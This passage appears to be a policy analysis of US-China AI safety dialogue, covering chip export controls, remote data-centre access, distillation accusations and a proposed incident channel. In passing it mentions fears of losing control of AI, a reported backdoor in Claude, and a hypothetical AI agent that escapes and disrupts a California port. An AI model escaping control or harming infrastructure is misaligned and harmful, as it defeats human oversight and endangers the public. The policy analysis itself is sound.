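Xi and Trump have both said publicly that AI could become hard to control, Xi in July and Trump on 20 November. When Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi, he said of superintelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was also under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

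In April, three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control with Chinese officials, researchers and company representatives. They report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they found a basis for structured dialogue. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they went there to argue for that conclusion and don't describe what their Chinese counterparts told them.

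The fear has not yet led either government to accept much constraint. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, calls the first meeting a success but expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". The article also gives the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the alert system will be used well.

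The exchange would also be lopsided at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American, as are the most capable agents, so Washington would probably have more accidents to admit than Beijing. Some American officials will ask why they should embarrass their own companies for so little in return. The best answer is that Chinese models are only months behind, and a warning system set up before Chinese agents reach the same level could give Washington the information it will want then. Beijing, meanwhile, is tempted to treat loss of control as an American problem for as long as it can.

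The fear of starting a war over an accident may be enough to sustain the channel, even if the two governments disagree about whether a superintelligent system would permanently escape human control. Officials who think that larger danger is science fiction still do not want to retaliate for an accident. The shared fear weakens only if one side sees an advantage in keeping the other unsure.

The signs that come before an accident are an easier place to start than accidents themselves. Kelly, a former White House official, brought to China a method that draws on intelligence work to spot early signs that people are losing control of a system. OpenAI had several such signs in May and June. A shared list of them would help developers in both countries without requiring either government to admit to anything.

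Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. The Hugging Face and Medicare timelines would suit such a conversation because they are already public. American officials could explain when someone should have raised the alarm or stopped the test. Chinese officials could explain who would have had to report the same events in China, and how soon.

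## Whether safety talks can survive the dispute over chips and models

To explain an AI accident, American and Chinese officials would have to discuss which model caused it and whose computers it ran on. The two governments are already arguing about models and computers. Washington limits China's access to advanced chips and some American models, and accuses Chinese companies of copying the models. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back.

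### The American restrictions

Washington has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The best chip Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and the seller needs a licence. Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times.

Until November 2026, U.S. export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government rejects the allegation.

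The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is meant to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. On the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, 750 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A company could rent smaller amounts in several places, but centres that share a workload count as one.

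The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts serving such a customer. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says companies with existing arrangements have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

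Washington has also begun to control access to models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and the company withdrew Fable from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted its controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order applied to foreigners in general, but China already had less access than most. Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and no Chinese institution was among the 150 organisations using it to find flaws in their own systems.

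Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can reduce the computing power a developer needs, so chip controls make it more attractive. The U.S. government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of distillation on an "industrial scale". China's government says the accusations are unfounded. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that a compromise would require the two countries to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to confirm it. That would be difficult, because a company copying a model may look much like any other large customer.

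### Beijing's response

Chinese officials condemned the November rule the day after it appeared. The Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

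China could do considerable damage by withholding minerals. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier Beijing extended it to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

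Beijing therefore refrained from an obvious form of retaliation, but only for two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. She added that China still requires licences for these minerals and bans exports to the U.S. military. Beijing can wait to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule, then restore the full ban.

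On 30 November China announced export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts. The controls apply to every country, and Beijing cited national security, so they are not clearly a reply to the chip rule. A day later the Commerce Ministry included the chip rule in a long list of complaints, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. By the start of December Beijing had not described any measure as retaliation for the rule.

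New Chinese decrees could make the rule harder to enforce. They allow the authorities to seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls, according to a U.S. government warning reported in The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. A company that runs data centres in Malaysia and also does business in China might be unable to obey both governments.

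China has its own security complaints about American AI. Xiao writes that the China National Vulnerability Database reported a backdoor (a hidden way in) in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The finding may have been a genuine discovery, a response to American restrictions on Chinese technology, or both. If the two governments were cooperating on safety, their engineers would examine such a claim together, but in the present dispute each side has reason to dismiss the other's warnings as politics.

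### The case for separation

MacCarthy and Schonander want the safety talks to leave out export controls, China's access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open-weight models. The two countries would face AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons even if they settled the chip dispute. If delegates tried to settle it in the safety talks, they could easily repeat the Geneva meeting of 2024, where trade complaints took up time meant for AI risks.

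Separating the talks from the dispute over chips and models would ease suspicion on both sides. It would also make the talks easier to defend in Congress, since members who want tighter chip controls could support them without giving up that goal. McGuire disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander about what the talks should achieve, but agrees that tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

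The Cold War offers some evidence that safety talks can survive a dispute over technology. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports of advanced technology, including computers, to communist countries. During those decades Washington and Moscow agreed on a partial nuclear test ban, rules for their navies and limits on missiles.

### Where the two subjects overlap

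AI safety talks concern the same chips and models that Washington restricts, so export controls will come up even if they are left off the agenda. Cold War negotiators, by contrast, could count missiles without discussing who was allowed to buy computers.

CAISI can download and test Chinese open-weight models, as it did with Kimi K3. Chinese researchers can't do the same with Mythos, and Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their products in China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The Americans would therefore know much more about Chinese models than the Chinese would about American ones. The two sides could partly avoid this by comparing their methods on an open-weight model, but they would learn little about the most dangerous closed models.

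Incident warnings raise a harder problem because they may expose breaches of American chip rules. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 advanced chips in Malaysia from an operator that lacks the necessary American licence, and the company's AI agent escapes and disrupts a port in California. American responders would most need to know where the agent was running so that someone could shut it down. But the location would also be evidence that the operator had broken the American licensing rule. That would give the company a reason to delay telling Beijing, and Beijing a reason to leave the location out of its warning.

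The same is true of records that might help officials trace a criminal. An American company that searched its customers' activity for signs of an attack might also find signs of distillation. If it shared those records with Washington, the government could use them to sanction a Chinese developer. In a related case in October, the State Department sanctioned a start-up whose founder had stolen AI secrets from Google, along with MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm that it accused of funding the start-up. MiraclePlus denies investing in the start-up, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

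Negotiated limits would overlap with export controls even more. Under the November rule, exporters are expected to keep records of who uses overseas data centres, and treaty inspectors would want much the same information. As long as Washington collects it to deny computing power to Chinese companies, Beijing has reason to help those companies hide their use of these data centres.

Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. Washington and Beijing could similarly promise not to use warnings sent through the incident channel to enforce export controls. The promise would be hard to keep, because officials who learned of smuggling could look for the same evidence elsewhere, and Congress might demand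 to see the warning. Even so, companies would have more reason to report an accident than they have now.

### Talks led by trade negotiators

The 2026 AI dialogue began inside the economic and trade consultations, so its leaders also manage the dispute over chips and models. In September the agenda covered AI along with tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent, who heads the Treasury, leads the AI talks with He Lifeng. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the November chip rule, says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

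This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, and their teams have many reasons to meet. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned to convene its agriculture working group soon afterwards. The officials who met in Geneva in 2024 had no comparable schedule of meetings. Bessent's part in the chip rule may also protect him from accusations of being soft on China.

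The link to trade might even make the talks more stable for a time. Beijing wants Washington to carry out a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that Washington exempted goods covered by the arrangement from the new tariffs it proposed in November. China therefore has something to lose by walking out of talks that matter to Bessent.

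That incentive would disappear if the trade talks failed. Several reports, including VOA's, say the truce ends on 10 January 2027. The two governments are negotiating an extension. The Business Times says Washington has warned that its planned 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods could double if the talks collapse. Critics in both capitals might then see a friendly AI meeting as weakness.

The arrangement also encourages bargaining. Bessent said in his November speech that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This aim is sensible for tariffs, but in safety talks it could lead the two sides to trade concessions, which Sheehan warns against. The chip rule leaves room for such deals because officials will consider licence applications "on a case-by-case basis", as Legal 500's *‘AI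 Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. Washington could approve more licences in exchange for minerals or promises about AI without changing the rule.

Beijing may also doubt that good behaviour in the talks would protect it from new restrictions. Washington issued the rule days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an alleged spying scandal. Chen Hong of East China Normal University argues in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments drove the decision. The state-run newspaper has an interest in this explanation, but Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department over chips the week before.

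### When Beijing has cut off talks before

China has twice suspended security talks in recent years because of a separate dispute. It suspended some talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and talks on arms control and nuclear nonproliferation in July 2024, because of U.S. arms sales to Taiwan. The table compares these cases with China's reactions to technology restrictions.

| American action | China's main response | Effect on talks |
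|---|---|---|
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Suspended cooperation | Climate talks resumed after about three months, military talks after more than a year |
| First broad AI chip controls, October 2022 | Protests and a trade complaint | Xi met Biden five weeks later and agreed to resume climate talks |
| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | Protests | Xi agreed to AI talks four weeks later |
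| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Suspended arms control talks | The leaders still agreed on human control of nuclear weapons that November |
| More chip controls, December 2024 | Banned mineral exports the next day | No regular AI talks were taking place |
| Blacklist extended to companies' subsidiaries, September 2025 | Widened its controls on rare earths | Trump threatened not to meet Xi, but they met and agreed the truce |
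| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Threatened countermeasures | Trump and Xi discussed AI three days later, but the official session is unconfirmed |

Beijing suspended talks because of disputes over Taiwan, but it answered chip controls with protests or trade restrictions. This suggests that the chip dispute is less likely than a Taiwan crisis to end the AI dialogue. The Shenzhen summit fits this pattern. Washington announced a new restriction just before the leaders met, which Xiao had advised against, yet Xi welcomed Trump warmly and pledged more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If so, Xi's restraint may depend on whether it prevents them.

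The comparison is imperfect because most of the earlier chip controls came when there was no AI dialogue to suspend. If Beijing wants to punish Washington for restricting AI, talks about AI are an obvious target. China announced its suspensions in 2022 and 2024, so its silence about the November session suggests that it has not formally suspended the dialogue. But the Geneva channel of 2024 ended without any announcement; officials never held a second meeting. The new dialogue could end the same way.

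### What would show that the talks are insulated

The first months of 2027 should be a clearer test of whether safety talks can survive the dispute. The truce expires on 10 January, the suspension of the minerals ban ends on 27 January, and companies need their licences by about 17 February. The new Congress also takes office in January, and The Straits Times reports that Democrats are expected to press for stricter chip controls.

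| Event in 2027 | Evidence that the talks are insulated | Evidence that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| The truce lapses or tariffs rise | The next AI session takes place on its announced date | Either government cancels it and cites trade |
| Washington enforces the chip rule | Beijing retaliates through trade but keeps the AI dialogue and channel open | Beijing suspends the dialogue or ignores a call |
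| A Chinese company has a serious AI accident | Beijing reports it, and Washington does not use the report for sanctions | Beijing hides it for fear of sanctions, or Washington uses the report to impose them |
| The leaders agree a longer truce | AI talks get their own technical staff and dates | Safety measures become a condition for chip licences or tariff cuts |

Even a routine AI session would be strong evidence that safety talks can survive the dispute if it took place in the week after new sanctions. A successful session during a friendly week would show little. The evidence would be even stronger if technical staff met after new sanctions without waiting for Bessent and He.

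Safety talks could also continue while tied to the dispute over chips and models. If Washington issued more chip licences in return for Chinese promises on safety, officials might meet more often. But either side could then threaten to end that deal, including the safety promises, whenever it wanted better trade terms.

Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue in response to a large American arms sale to Taiwan, even if the two governments had kept export controls off the agenda.
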